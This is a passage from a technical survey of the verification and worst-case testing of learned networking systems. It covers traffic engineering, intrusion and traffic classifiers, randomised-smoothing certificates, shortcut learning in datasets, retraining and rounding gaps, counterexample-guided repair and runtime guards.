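These figures understate the loss of traffic. Each delivered unit uses at least one link, so the optimum can't deliver more than the total link capacity. On Cogentco, demand pinning therefore delivers at least 33.9% less than the optimum for the demand that MetaOpt found, and probably much less. Restricting the search to more realistic demands, where large flows stay between nearby sites, lowered the gap only to 33.4%.

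Namyar and colleagues describe each gap as a lower bound on the worst case, because limiting the demand values, searching clusters separately and stopping after 20 minutes can all miss worse demands. The dual constraints are exact, so without these shortcuts a solver that finished would return the true maximum. The bad cases are useful even without an upper bound. They showed that demand pinning does badly when small demands travel far, and pinning only those between nearby sites made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

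### A sixfold gap in a learned system

Namyar, Schapira and colleagues (2024) applied a similar search to learned traffic engineering in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*. Earlier tools needed an exact description of every component or tried inputs with little guidance. Namyar and colleagues report that their "gray-box" method, which does not need an exact description of every component, runs faster and finds substantially worse cases. They found that a state-of-the-art learned pipeline can perform six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its developers had found.

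The result proves that bad cases exist, but it does not bound how bad they can get or show how much of the gap better training could remove. If the pipeline had to choose its routing before seeing the demand, some of the gap would be unavoidable for any model.

Failing to find a bad case is even weaker evidence. *MetaEase*, which presents a tool that analyses a heuristic's source code, also tests hill climbing, a search that repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that increase the gap. On a four-site network, four searches from random starting demands ran for 20 minutes each and found no gap. A fifth, from a hand-picked demand, found a gap of 398 units in five minutes. An operator who had run only the first four might have concluded that the heuristic was optimal.

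DOTE's own robustness tests have a similar weakness. Perry and colleagues multiplied each demand by an independent random factor. With changes of up to 35% on GEANT, a European research network, DOTE was on average 3.8% from the oracle, and within 28% in 99% of cases. But independent changes largely cancel out on a link that carries many demands. If a link carries 100 equal demands, random changes of up to 35% typically move its total load by about 2%, whereas a worst-case search can raise all 100 by 35% and lower demands elsewhere.

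### Failed links and changed topologies

When a link fails, DOTE's sites drop the tunnels that use it and divide the traffic among the remaining tunnels in proportion to their old shares. A split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0, 0.75 and 0.25 if the first tunnel fails.

Suppose those three tunnels are separate paths with capacities of 10, 5 and 5, and the demand is 8. Before the failure, the busiest path carries 48% of its capacity, compared with 40% under the best split. After the first path fails, the second carries 120% of its capacity, although an even split would keep both remaining paths at 80%. A model can therefore be close to optimal on the intact network and still cause an avoidable overload after one failure.

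In tests with up to 20 randomly chosen link failures, DOTE often did better than a forecast-based method that knew in advance which links would fail. Perry and colleagues conclude that errors in the demand forecast did more harm than the failures. They tested 1,700 random failure cases on Microsoft's network. Checking the failure of each link on its own would be practical even on Cogentco, which has 243 links, but that network has 29,403 possible pairs of failures and about 2.4 million sets of three.

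The list of tunnels, not the model, determines whether traffic can still reach its destination after links fail, so an operator can check this without a neural network verifier. If a pair of sites has four tunnels that share no link, at least one survives any three link failures. Tunnels that follow shortest paths often share links, so a single failure could disable all of them.

Planned changes to the network also limit what a proof covers. DOTE's input contains demands but not link capacities, so upgrading a link doesn't by itself change the model's splits. In the two-path example, raising the second path's capacity from 5 to 10 makes the even split optimal, and the two-to-one split becomes 1.33 times worse than the optimum. The structural guarantees still hold after the upgrade, but any proof about the optimality gap has to be repeated. Adding a site changes the number of inputs and outputs,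 so it requires a new model.

### Graph neural networks

Perry and colleagues suggest using a graph neural network to build the network's layout into the model. Such a model keeps a list of numbers for each site and updates it over several rounds by combining it with the lists of neighbouring sites. The model applies the same trained weights at every site, so it can run on a network with a different number of sites or links.

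The shared weights don't make the solver's query smaller, because every site has different inputs and needs its own copy of the units in every round. With 64 ReLUs per site in each of four rounds, the query for Cogentco would contain about 50,000 ReLUs, compared with at most 640 in DOTE. Each round also passes uncertainty from one site to its neighbours, which links the copies tightly and loosens the bounds.

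The resulting proof would cover only one layout. Covering link failures in the same query requires a yes-or-no variable for each link that determines whether its messages count. With 243 links, that gives 2²⁴³ combinations. An operator can reduce this number by allowing only one or two failures at a time, but this method is still far from able to produce a proof for every layout on which the model could run.

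### Are there any proofs?

Formal proofs about learned routing are scarce. The studies described here guarantee some structural properties by design and find bad cases by search, but none proves a limit on how far a trained routing model can be from optimal.

Recent work on related systems also favours searching for bad cases. Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, extend MetaOpt's two-level search to several models that together decide where a cloud provider places virtual machines. They found cases up to four times worse than the operator's evaluation had detected. They argue that existing verifiers can't assess such systems because performance depends on long histories and on predictions that vary at random. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) likewise calls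 a proof about the throughput of the learned congestion controller Sage intractable in practice, because the proof would have to model the operating system and the link over hundreds of round trips.

Those objections apply less to DOTE, because the performance of each decision depends only on the splits and the next demand matrix, provided the routing doesn't change the demand. A proof therefore looks feasible for a small network with a narrow range of demand histories.

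Formal tools can also check the routing that a network uses, regardless of how it was chosen. *Weighted NetKAT* (2026) extends a language for describing networks to prove best-case and worst-case guarantees, and uses the Abilene network as its example. It leaves behaviour that depends on quantities, such as load balancing, to future work. That gap matters because overloaded links are the main risk when a model sets the split ratios.

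## What has to be checked in a learned traffic classifier?

A traffic classifier is the model in computer networks most like an image classifier. It is trained on labelled data, and a slightly altered attack is usually still an attack, so local robustness has a clear meaning. But the measurements of a flow depend on one another in ways that pixels don't, and labelled traffic often contains accidental clues to the label that a robustness test cannot detect.

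### Impossible flows and missed flows

A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. A robustness test that lets each feature change by 10% includes the point with 11 packets, 4,500 bytes and a mean of 550. No flow has those values, because 4,500 bytes in 11 packets gives a mean of 409. If the model mislabels that point, the counterexample is spurious. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* that the usual methods of generating adversarial examples ignore such constraints.

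As with Pensieve's throughputs and download times, the missing constraint (total = mean × count) multiplies two unknowns, so a solver would need a separate query for each packet count. It is simpler to give the model individual packet sizes and leave out the totals and means.

Real traffic also varies by much more than 10% for harmless reasons. Sending 14,600 bytes takes 10 packets if each can carry 1,460 bytes, but 12 if a tunnel along the route lowers the limit to 1,220. The packet count rises by 20% and the largest packet shrinks by 16%, although the content is the same. A lost packet can add a 200 ms pause to a connection whose packets normally arrive a millisecond apart.

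The standard robustness test also works poorly for a classifier that reads packets one by one. A single retransmission near the start of a flow moves every later packet down one place, so an input that held the size of a 40-byte acknowledgement may now hold that of a 1,500-byte data packet. A test that changes each input by at most a small ε doesn't cover such a flow. It can therefore miss failures that could happen every day, and it can also report failures that cannot happen.

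Some feasible changes to traffic should change its label. A flood of requests slowed to one a minute becomes ordinary browsing, so a rule requiring the label "attack" at every speed would be wrong.

### What an operator would ask for

| Requirement | As a property | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The label survives feasible changes of timing and size | For every flow x in a range and every allowed change t, model(t(x)) = model(x) | Whether the allowed changes match real ones |
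| The label does not rest on incidental fields | Two flows that differ only in the fields in L get the same label | Incidental fields that nobody listed |
| Errors on critical classes are rare | Every flow that fits a description of the attack gets the label "attack" | Attacks that do not fit the description |
| Unfamiliar traffic raises a flag | Every flow far enough from the training data gets the label "unknown" | Unfamiliar traffic that resembles the training data |

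The third requirement concerns a frequency, which a solver cannot measure, so checking it also requires a test on labelled traffic. If a classifier misses none of 3,000 independently chosen attack flows, its miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only while live attacks resemble the sample.

### Certificates from random noise

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is early work on the first requirement. It certifies three systems: Kitsune, which learns from benign traffic alone and flags whatever it cannot reconstruct well; CADE, which flags traffic from classes absent in training; and ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes.

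Their method builds on randomised smoothing, which replaces the model's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input:

1. Add random noise to the flow's features 100 times and take the most common label.
2. Repeat with 10,000 new copies and compute a lower confidence limit p on that label's share of the votes. If p is below one half, there is no certificate.
3. Convert p into a radius r = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve.
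4. Multiply r by the noise scale wᵢ of each feature i. The result is the largest change in that feature alone that is certain to leave the vote unchanged.

If p is 0.99, r is 2.33, so a feature with a noise scale of 0.1 can change by 0.23 and one with a scale of 0.01 by 0.023. Ordinary smoothing uses the same scale for every feature. BARS learns a separate scale for each, so that the noisy copies lie close to the model's decision boundary in as many features as possible.

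The table gives the mean radius for benign traffic and, in brackets, the time taken for 1,000 samples in Kitsune and 10,000 in the other two. Beta-CROWN is a complete verifier and a component of alpha-beta-CROWN.

| Method | Kitsune (Mirai data) | CADE | ACID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN | 0.290 (10,055 s) | 0.0085 (1,480 s) | Cannot handle the model |
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.195 (13 s) | 0.0088 (5 s) | 0.312 (30 s) |
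| BARS, linear version | 0.341 (14 s) | 0.0178 (6 s) | 0.395 (30 s) |
| BARS, nonlinear version | 0.421 (20 s) | 0.0229 (11 s) | 0.484 (35 s) |

BARS certifies larger changes than the alternatives. Its voting step needs only the model's labels, so it can handle ACID, which the complete verifiers cannot. Learning the noise scales also requires the model's scores and gradients. The speed comparison is less fair, because Wang and colleagues ran the complete verifiers once for each of 100 perturbation sizes. A binary search would find the radius to within 1% of the tested range in seven runs. On Kitsune, that would still take about 700 seconds, or 50 times as long as the linear version of BARS.

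The mean radius can also overstate robustness. Two features with limits of 0.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.5, but an attacker who can alter the first needs a change of only just over 0.1. Each limit also assumes that no other feature changes. When all the features change together, the linear version requires Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ r², where δᵢ is the change in feature i. If Kitsune's 100 features all change by the same fraction of their limits, that fraction can be at most a tenth.

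A more serious weakness of the nonlinear version is that its theorem guarantees the same label for a changed flow only if the noise added to that flow is adjusted to suit the change. A live system cannot make this adjustment because the change is unknown. The linear version's figures are therefore safer to rely on.

Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on noisy copies of its data. This cut one standard evasion method's success rate from 100% to 40%, but another's only to 85%.

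BARS still treats features as independent, so its certified regions include impossible flows and leave out retransmissions. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by certifying against padding, delays and inserted packets together. It reports stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six models and two data sets. Like BARS, it certifies the neighbourhood of one flow at a time.

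### Rules for whole classes of traffic

*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that cover every flow of a certain kind. Flood and colleagues describe it as the first use of neural network verification for intrusion detection, although *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (2024) appeared six months earlier. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) already verified properties over all inputs, but Flood and colleagues note that those properties were unrelated to how attacks work.

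Flood and colleagues' model has two hidden layers and about 44,000 parameters. Its inputs are the protocol, the time since the last flow between the same two addresses, and, for each of the first few packets, the size, direction, control flags and time since the previous packet. They left out means and deviations because those depend on other features.

The main rules for detecting denial-of-service attacks on a web server are:

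- a normal connection and web request, with ordinary timing and a reasonable gap since the previous flow, is benign;
- the same request arriving very soon after the previous flow is malicious (the paper prints "benign" here, apparently by mistake);
- a normal connection with unusually long pauses between packets is malicious;
- a malformed connection or request is malicious.

Training and checking alternate. A search finds flows that meet a rule's conditions but that the model mislabels, and the model is then trained on them with the correct labels. Marabou, the solver used in the Aurora checks, then tries to prove the rule. When Marabou returns a flow that could never occur, such as one with a negative duration, a person tightens the rule's conditions. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of this.

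Verifying all the rules takes about eight minutes for the small model. The rule for benign web requests also held for seven larger models, but the time needed to verify it rose from 41 seconds to five and a half hours as the number of parameters grew 65-fold.

Either/or conditions also take a lot of computation. Allowing each of ten packets to travel in either direction would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. Flood and colleagues therefore covered only four common patterns of directions, which account for about 60% of the malicious training traffic.

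### Does it work on other data?

All the models in the next table were trained on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks. They were tested on a similar dataset from 2018 and on new traffic that Flood and colleagues generated with different bandwidths and page sizes. LUCID is a published attack detector.

| Model | 2018 data | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, ordinary training | 0.558 | 0.562 |
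| LUCID | 0.542 | 0.547 |
| Small model, trained on the rules | 0.911 | 0.952 |

The paper labels these scores both "F1" and "accuracy". The test sets contain equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, so a detector that flagged every flow would score 0.5 on accuracy and 0.67 on F1. Whichever measure the paper used, the first two models are nearly useless outside their own data set.

A control experiment shows that a proof of robustness wouldn't have helped. Flood and colleagues trained the same small model to be locally robust with ε = 0.1 and verified its robustness at every input point, but it scored 0.579 on the test data. Both models were trained adversarially and successfully verified, so the difference in their scores probably came from the content of the rules.

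The rules also helped the model detect kinds of attack missing from its training data. When trained with the rules on only denial-of-service traffic, it scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on repeated attempts to guess passwords, compared with less than 0.5 after ordinary training. Both kinds of attack open many connections in quick succession, a pattern the rules had trained the model to detect.

That clue can also mislead, because many people in an office may share one public address, so their ordinary visits to a popular site arrive in quick succession from what looks like a single source. A model that provably obeys the second rule will always raise an alarm for visits that meet the rule's conditions.

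### How much traffic do the rules cover?

The verified attack rules cover 66% of the malicious flows in the denial-of-service training data and 83% in the test data. The full set, including rules that the solver did not verify, covers at least 99.9% in both. The benign rule covers 7% in the training data and 2% in the test data.

Flood and colleagues take this to confirm that the rules reflect real traffic. They do not report how many benign flows meet the attack rules' conditions, which matters because a rule that classified every flow as malicious would also cover 100% of attacks.

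The fourth rule comes close to that. It requires a well-formed connection to open with a packet of exactly 52 bytes. Linux machines typically send 60 bytes because they include a timestamp, so the rule as written classifies their ordinary web requests as malicious, along with any connection that isn't a web request. A model that satisfied it on mixed traffic could hardly score above 0.9, so the solver probably verified a narrower version.

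Flood and colleagues also used the solver to find a model's weak points. They started from malicious flows and let the solver change only the features that an attacker controls. It could only increase their values, because a sender can delay or pad a packet but cannot make it arrive before it was sent. The model was most sensitive to changes in timing, while changing only the control flags never altered the label. An operator can use such results to identify which features need more varied training data.

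### Shortcuts in the data

A model takes a shortcut when it learns a clue that happens to match the labels in one data set but has nothing to do with the task. This risk grew as researchers stopped choosing features by hand. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018) presented deep learning's ability to select features through training, without an expert, as an advantage.

By 2022, Jacobs and colleagues had warned in *AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes* that high scores could hide such problems. Their tool, Trustee, imitates a trained model with a decision tree, as Metis does, to show which fields the model depends on. Flood and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that simple models with few features can also score highly on common data sets, which suggests that the data sets are too easy.

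Two papers from 2025 found similar problems in classifiers of encrypted traffic. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that most proposed classifiers had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because they relied on old data sets. Under TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, a model can learn only the length of an encrypted message, but many designers had assumed that the encrypted bytes also contain faint patterns it could learn.

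Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments in which they hid parts of the input from leading classifiers. They conclude that careless choices of input lead to overfitting, particularly to values set at random when a connection opens. TCP sequence numbers, for example, start at a random value and then count the bytes sent, so packets from one connection have similar numbers. If some of those packets are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can label the test packets by matching their sequence numbers to those in the training set, without learning anything about the application.

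Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, re-examined classifiers modelled on language models such as BERT. According to the paper, these classifiers had a claimed accuracy of up to 98%, but they performed poorly without the shortcuts, which would be absent in real use. The exception was Pcap-Encoder, which Zhao and colleagues designed to extract information from packet headers, but they doubt that such a complex model is practical. For intrusion detection, Flood and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which F1 scores fell from nearly perfect to below 0.5 when the test data came from another data set.

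Encrypted traffic still contains some usable information. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) compares classifiers after removing the server name, which a TLS connection often reveals when it opens. One of them, LEXNet, was 85–87% accurate on CipherSpectrum, a modern data set that Wickramasinghe and colleagues built, and 76–79% accurate on two other data sets. LEXNet may still have relied on other shortcuts to reach that accuracy.

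### Can a formal property catch a shortcut?

Checking local robustness cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and a shortcut may even make a model look more robust. Every packet has a time-to-live counter, which usually starts at 64 or 128 depending on the operating system and drops by one at each router. Suppose that all the attacks in a data set came from machines of one type, two routers away, and arrived with a value of 62, while all the benign traffic arrived with 126. A classifier that calls anything below 94 an attack is right on every packet in the data set, but it has learned to recognise an operating system rather than an attack. It still looks robust, because no change of up to 31 in the counter alters any label.

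An independence property, which lets chosen inputs take any value, exposes this fault immediately. The label changes when the solver raises the counter from 62 to 126 and holds every other input fixed. But someone first has to suspect the counter, and an engineer who suspects it can delete that input, which makes the property hold without a proof.

The same applies to encrypted content. Many of the classifiers that Wickramasinghe and colleagues surveyed read the first 784 bytes of a session, which is also the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Proving that a large model's label does not depend on hundreds of bytes would be hard, but they are easy to remove from the input.

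A proof is more useful when a field is partly informative. A flow's sequence numbers start at a random value, but the differences between successive numbers show how much data was sent. The right property to prove is that adding the same amount to every sequence number in a flow leaves the label unchanged. Like the symbolic properties of Zangooei and colleagues, this property compares the model's outputs on two related inputs, so an existing solver could check it on a small ReLU model.

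Some shortcuts can't be tied to a specific field. If one laboratory recorded all the attacks and another recorded all the benign traffic, a model might tell them apart by small differences in timing. Timing is also real evidence of an attack, so an operator can't delete it or require the model to ignore it. Testing on data from a different network is a better way to find that kind of shortcut. Rules can also contain shortcuts, as the 52-byte requirement shows, and a solver would not detect them when proving that a model satisfies the rule.

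### Traffic that the model has never seen

Robustness is a poor predictor of whether a detector will catch new kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four detectors in two ways. The first test applied small changes, of at most 0.2, to known attacks. The second left a whole family of attacks out of training and measured how many attacks from that family each detector caught.

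With the strongest changes, detection stayed between 90.9% and 99.7%. For the missing families, average detection was much lower:

| Detector | Share of unseen attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% |
| 1D convolutional network | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 22.8% |

The first two detectors are collections of decision trees, and the last two are neural networks. Every detector did at least 24 percentage points better on altered attacks than on new ones. These are test results, but a proof of robustness to the same small changes would also not show how well a detector handles new attack families.

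One response is to let the classifier output "unknown". *UDFS* (2025) combines a typical example of each known application with adjustable thresholds to recognise traffic that belongs to none of them. A solver could look for a failure of this scheme by searching for a flow well outside the range of the training data that the model still places close to a known application. However, the solver cannot determine how far outside that range a flow must be to count as a failure.

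The flag also has to be rare on ordinary traffic. CADE wrongly flagged 3.5% of flows from known classes in one test, and retraining with BARS noise reduced this to 1.9%. On a network with a million such flows a day, the lower rate would still produce 19,000 false alarms daily.

### Rule trees that are correct by construction

Some traffic classification needs no learned judgement. A firewall has a list of rules in order of priority and must find the first one that matches each packet. Checking thousands of rules in turn is slow, so engineers arrange them in a decision tree. NeuroCuts, a system from 2019, uses reinforcement learning to build that tree.

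At each branch, the policy divides the range of possible packets, and ordinary code then copies every rule into each part where it could apply. Suppose rule 1 blocks port 22 and rule 2 allows everything else. If the policy divides the ports at 1,024, the lower part receives both rules and the upper part receives only rule 2. Wherever the policy divides the range, each packet falls in a part that contains every rule that could match it, so searching that part in order of priority finds the right rule.

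A badly trained policy can therefore produce a slow or large tree, but it cannot cause a wrong match. The neural network runs only before packets arrive, so an operator can measure the finished tree's depth and memory use directly and reject the tree if either is too large.

This design works because the rules already define the correct answer for every packet. Intrusion detection has no such rules, since a complete set for recognising attacks would make the learned model unnecessary.

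## How far does a proof carry over to the running network, and what follows a failed check?

A proof covers the live system only to the extent that the system matches the mathematical function the solver checked. That function has fixed weights and, in principle, exact arithmetic. The network runs a program that computes roughly the same function, with other code around it, and the function changes when somebody retrains the model.

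Counterexamples carry over to the running network more easily than proofs. An engineer can feed a counterexample to the deployed program and see whether the fault occurs there too, but can't confirm a proof by testing inputs one by one, because it covers infinitely many of them.

### Replaced units and random choices

The proofs about Aurora apply to retrained ReLU versions, which earn similar rewards but are not interchangeable with the original. This is the largest gap and the easiest to close, since operators can deploy the verified version. Zangooei and colleagues recommend piecewise-linear units and compact models wherever they do not reduce performance. Operators need to make that choice before training. If they need a curved function, the solver can enclose it between straight lines, but a loose enclosure leaves more queries unanswered.

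Most checks also assume that the policy always takes its top-scoring action, or the mean of its distribution. This leaves no gap between the proof and the live system if that system does the same, but a wide one if it still draws actions at random. Suppose a solver proves that Aurora's mean output is at most −0.25 under heavy loss. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the sender could still speed up in up to 31% of those decisions. Keeping that share below 1% would require proving that the mean is below about −1.16.

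When a policy chooses from a list of options, the probability of each choice depends on exponentials, which the solvers cannot encode directly. Zangooei and colleagues leave such policies to future work, but linear inequalities can still bound the probabilities. If a solver proves that some other option always scores at least g higher than the forbidden one, the policy picks the forbidden option with probability at most 1/(1 + eᵍ), which is about 1% for g = 4.6.

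Turning off the random draw closes the gap, but it also changes how the system behaves. Pensieve now chooses 1200 kbps on a steady 1200 kbps link only by chance, so without the draw it would never choose that rate. An operator who makes a policy deterministic therefore has to measure its performance again.

### Rounding

Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeuroCodeBench* that the usual mathematical view of a neural network assumes infinite precision. Deployed models may use 16-bit floating-point numbers or integers as small as four bits, and they often run on parallel hardware, where the order of additions can change the result slightly.

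The repaired toy controller shows which proofs this can invalidate. Its output is −0.5 for every loss rate above 40%. Suppose a device rounds each unit's output to the nearest multiple of 1/256, as 8-bit arithmetic might. At 80% loss, the two units hold 205/256 and 102/256, and the controller outputs −0.505. At 80.1% loss, they hold 205/256 and 103/256, and it outputs −0.497. The output rises with the loss rate, so the rounded controller violates monotonicity with zero tolerance, which the exact controller satisfies. The property "if x ≥ 0.8, then y is negative" still holds, because rounding moves the output from −0.5 by at most 0.008.

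Rounding errors of this size hardly affect a sending rate. In the counterexample where Aurora fails to slow down under heavy loss, its output is exactly 0, so rounding could make it satisfy or violate the rule without visibly changing the rate. Rounding matters more for policies that pick from a list, because it can decide between two options with almost equal scores.

Verifiers have given wrong answers, such as those for which the tool ACT was penalized in the 2026 competition, but the cause could be either rounding or ordinary programming errors. The easiest protection is to prove the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error, for example y < −0.01 instead of y < 0. A more thorough approach is to verify the program itself. NeuroCodeBench provides neural networks written in plain C for testing software verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language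 Challenge* (2025) also argues that guarantees should extend to the implementation.

### Code around the model, and retraining

The same paper notes that neural networks rarely run as stand-alone programs, and that language support for verifying the larger systems around them is at an early stage. In networking, the surrounding code often includes manual overrides, which can make a counterexample harmless. For example, a line that halves the rate whenever loss exceeds 90% would remove the faulty toy controller's only fault.

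An override can also invalidate a proof about a sequence of decisions. The Pensieve checks assume that the next state's "previous bitrate" is the one the model just chose. If other code replaces that choice, the assumption is false, and the live player can enter states that the proof does not cover. Including the override in the query fixes this. Most overrides are simple if-then rules, which mixed-integer and SMT solvers handle the same way they handle a ReLU's two cases.

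Retraining voids a proof, and some of Pensieve's queries did go from safe to unsafe with further training. Zangooei and colleagues also found that the share of unanswered queries varied between snapshots and that later snapshots could be harder to check, so a retrained model may perform better but have no proof.

The operator therefore has to repeat every query after retraining and keep the old model in service until the new one passes. The three Pensieve properties require 24 queries of up to ten minutes each, or at most four hours if one solver runs them in turn. The larger radio policy requires 420 queries, or up to 70 hours. Those times would be short enough for a model retrained every month but too long for one that learns continuously.

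### Training on counterexamples

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that a counterexample can indicate that the model needs more training or data, be added to the training data, or show engineers where to override the model. More training alone is not a reliable fix, since two of Aurora's properties failed at every stage of training.

Ouroboros automates the second use. Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021) describe an early version in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*. This version trains a model, sends it to a verifier, adds each counterexample to the training data with a correct answer, and trains again. They tried it on a learned database index, which had to place every key within ε positions of its correct location, whether or not the key was in the database. The loop started with ε = 100 and raised it by 50 whenever a model still failed after five rounds of retraining.

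Tan and colleagues used 190,000 evenly scattered keys, which they chose as an easy case. Of the ten models in the index's second stage, six passed immediately. Three needed six rounds of retraining and passed only with ε at 150. The last needed 13 rounds and two relaxations, so its final bound was 200. The guarantee is therefore real but may be weaker than the one the operator asked for, and the loop may never produce a verified model. All ten models are linear, so the difficulty lay in fitting the data within the bound.

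*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports verified models for five applications and an average speed-up of 2.8 times over the plain loop. Congestion control is harder for such a loop because a counterexample has no obvious correct answer. The program can work out where a missing key would go in an index, but the rule for a sender at 95% loss requires only that the rate fall, so someone has to choose by how much. Canopy avoids this by rewarding the model for its verifier's score instead of giving it correct answers.

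### Repairing a policy over many decisions

When a violation spans a whole run, a correct output for one input is not enough to repair the policy. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes adjusting the policy's weights to maximize reward while making every known counterexample safe. Testing each adjustment would require simulating complete runs, and the training gradients can grow out of control when the same model acts many times in a row.

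They therefore train a second model, a safety critic, to predict the smallest safety margin that a run will reach. Suppose that on the toy link with a capacity of 10, a state is safe while loss is below 95%. A sender at a rate of 120 loses 92%, which is still safe, but the faulty controller will push its rate past 200 within 17 decisions, so a good critic predicts a negative margin for that starting state.

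Each round of repair first trains the critic until it gives every known counterexample a negative score, then changes the policy until the critic's scores for those states are no longer negative. The critic can be wrong about the changed policy, so these two steps repeat until the policy no longer fails on the known counterexamples. A verifier then looks for new ones.

If the verifier is complete and the loop ends, the repaired policy is safe, but the loop may not end. The critic can forget what was wrong with the original policy, which lets the policy return to its old weights. Boetius and Leue say that keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this return. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that such loops end for some simpler models but need not end in a general setting.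 The question remained open for neural networks.

The loss in performance is unknown because Boetius and Leue report no experiments. Their method also assumes that each combination of state and action leads to exactly one next state, which can be true of a simulated link but not of an Internet path shared with other senders.

### Models that obey a rule by construction

An operator can avoid the loop for monotonicity by restricting the weights. In a ReLU model, multiply the weights along each route from the loss input to the output. If no product is positive, the output can never rise with loss, because a ReLU never reverses the direction of a change. The faulty toy controller has products of −2 and 3, so it breaks the restriction. The repaired one behaves exactly like

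y = −0.5 + 2·ReLU(0.4 − x),

which has one route, with a product of −2.

This guarantee covers every input, needs no solver and still holds after retraining, as long as the restriction stays in place. It also holds under rounding if the device adds the terms in a fixed order, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger. Zangooei and colleagues mention monotone architectures as an option but do not test one.

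The drawback is that a model required to send more slowly when any loss reading rises cannot learn sensible exceptions. Suppose loss is 5% now. If it was also 5% before the sender last sped up, it is probably random and not a sign of congestion. Higher loss in the older reading is therefore a reason to send faster. The model could learn this if the restriction applied only to the latest reading.

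Higher throughput could raise all six of Pensieve's bitrate scores but raise the score for 300 kbps so much that Pensieve switches down to that bitrate. Policies that score a list of options therefore need a different output. In Pensieve's case, having the model output one number and rounding it to the nearest bitrate solves the problem.

### When the solver runs out of time

After a timeout, the operator can try another solver or a smaller model, or split the input range and check the pieces separately. If some pieces remain unresolved, a conventional algorithm can take over whenever the measurements fall inside them.

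That last option works only if the system spends most of its time in the proved region. A controller that used Aurora only inside the region proved at 70% coverage might switch to CUBIC whenever the link was healthy.

### Rules enforced on the output

An operator can correct the model's decisions instead of changing the model. The simplest kind of enforcement replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. For the toy controller, a single line could require y to be at most −0.1 whenever loss is 80% or more. *Towards Integrating Formal Methods into ML-Based Systems for Networking* (Gong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2023) was an early argument for combining formal methods with machine learning in networking.

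The rule then holds for every decision, whatever the weights, as long as the line that enforces it is correct. That line takes almost no computing time and doesn't reduce performance while the model already obeys the rule. When the line changes a decision, the quality of the result depends on how good the rule is.

Rules that compare two decisions are harder to enforce because the program receives only one set of measurements at a time. It cannot detect that the policy would have given a slice 3 units instead of 29 if the readings had been slightly different. It could limit each change to five units, but a slice that suddenly needed to go from 3 units to 29 would then need six decisions to get there.

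### Handing control to a conventional algorithm

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied a guard that switches from Pensieve to Buffer-Based, a simple bitrate algorithm, when it detects signs that Pensieve can't handle the current conditions. They used six sets of traces, two recorded on mobile networks and four artificial, training on each set and testing on all six.

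Pensieve beat Buffer-Based whenever training and test data came from the same set. In the 30 mismatched combinations it usually lost, and sometimes did worse than choosing bitrates at random. Rotman and colleagues compared three triggers for the switch:

| Trigger | Training time | Time per decision | Result in the mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent throughput looks unlike the training data | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Best average and best worst case |
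| Five separately trained policies disagree | About 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | Average below random choice |
| Five predictions of future reward disagree | About 4 hours per prediction model | 4 ms | Highest best case |

All three performed better than Pensieve without a guard, both on average and in the worst case. Disagreement between policies was a poor signal of trouble, probably because training can produce several good policies that differ even in familiar conditions. To avoid constant false alarms, the threshold had to be so high that the guard missed real trouble.

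The guards also reduced performance somewhat in familiar conditions, where every guarded version scored between Buffer-Based and plain Pensieve. Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that this loss was the same for all three. A lower threshold gives more protection in unfamiliar conditions but loses more of the model's advantage in familiar ones.

None of these triggers comes with a proof. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) argues for predicting safety violations rather than detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. Its monitor adjusts its margin of error as new data arrive, and its guarantee holds however far conditions drift from the training data. The guarantee is probabilistic, though, so the monitor can still miss a violation.

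### Does a guard make verification unnecessary?

For limits on single outputs, there is little point in proving anything about the model if a few lines of code can stop every harmful decision. For example, the two limits on speeding up that kept the toy sender's rate below about 15.3 are easy to enforce directly. The proof by hand then applies to any model, including one too large for a solver to check.

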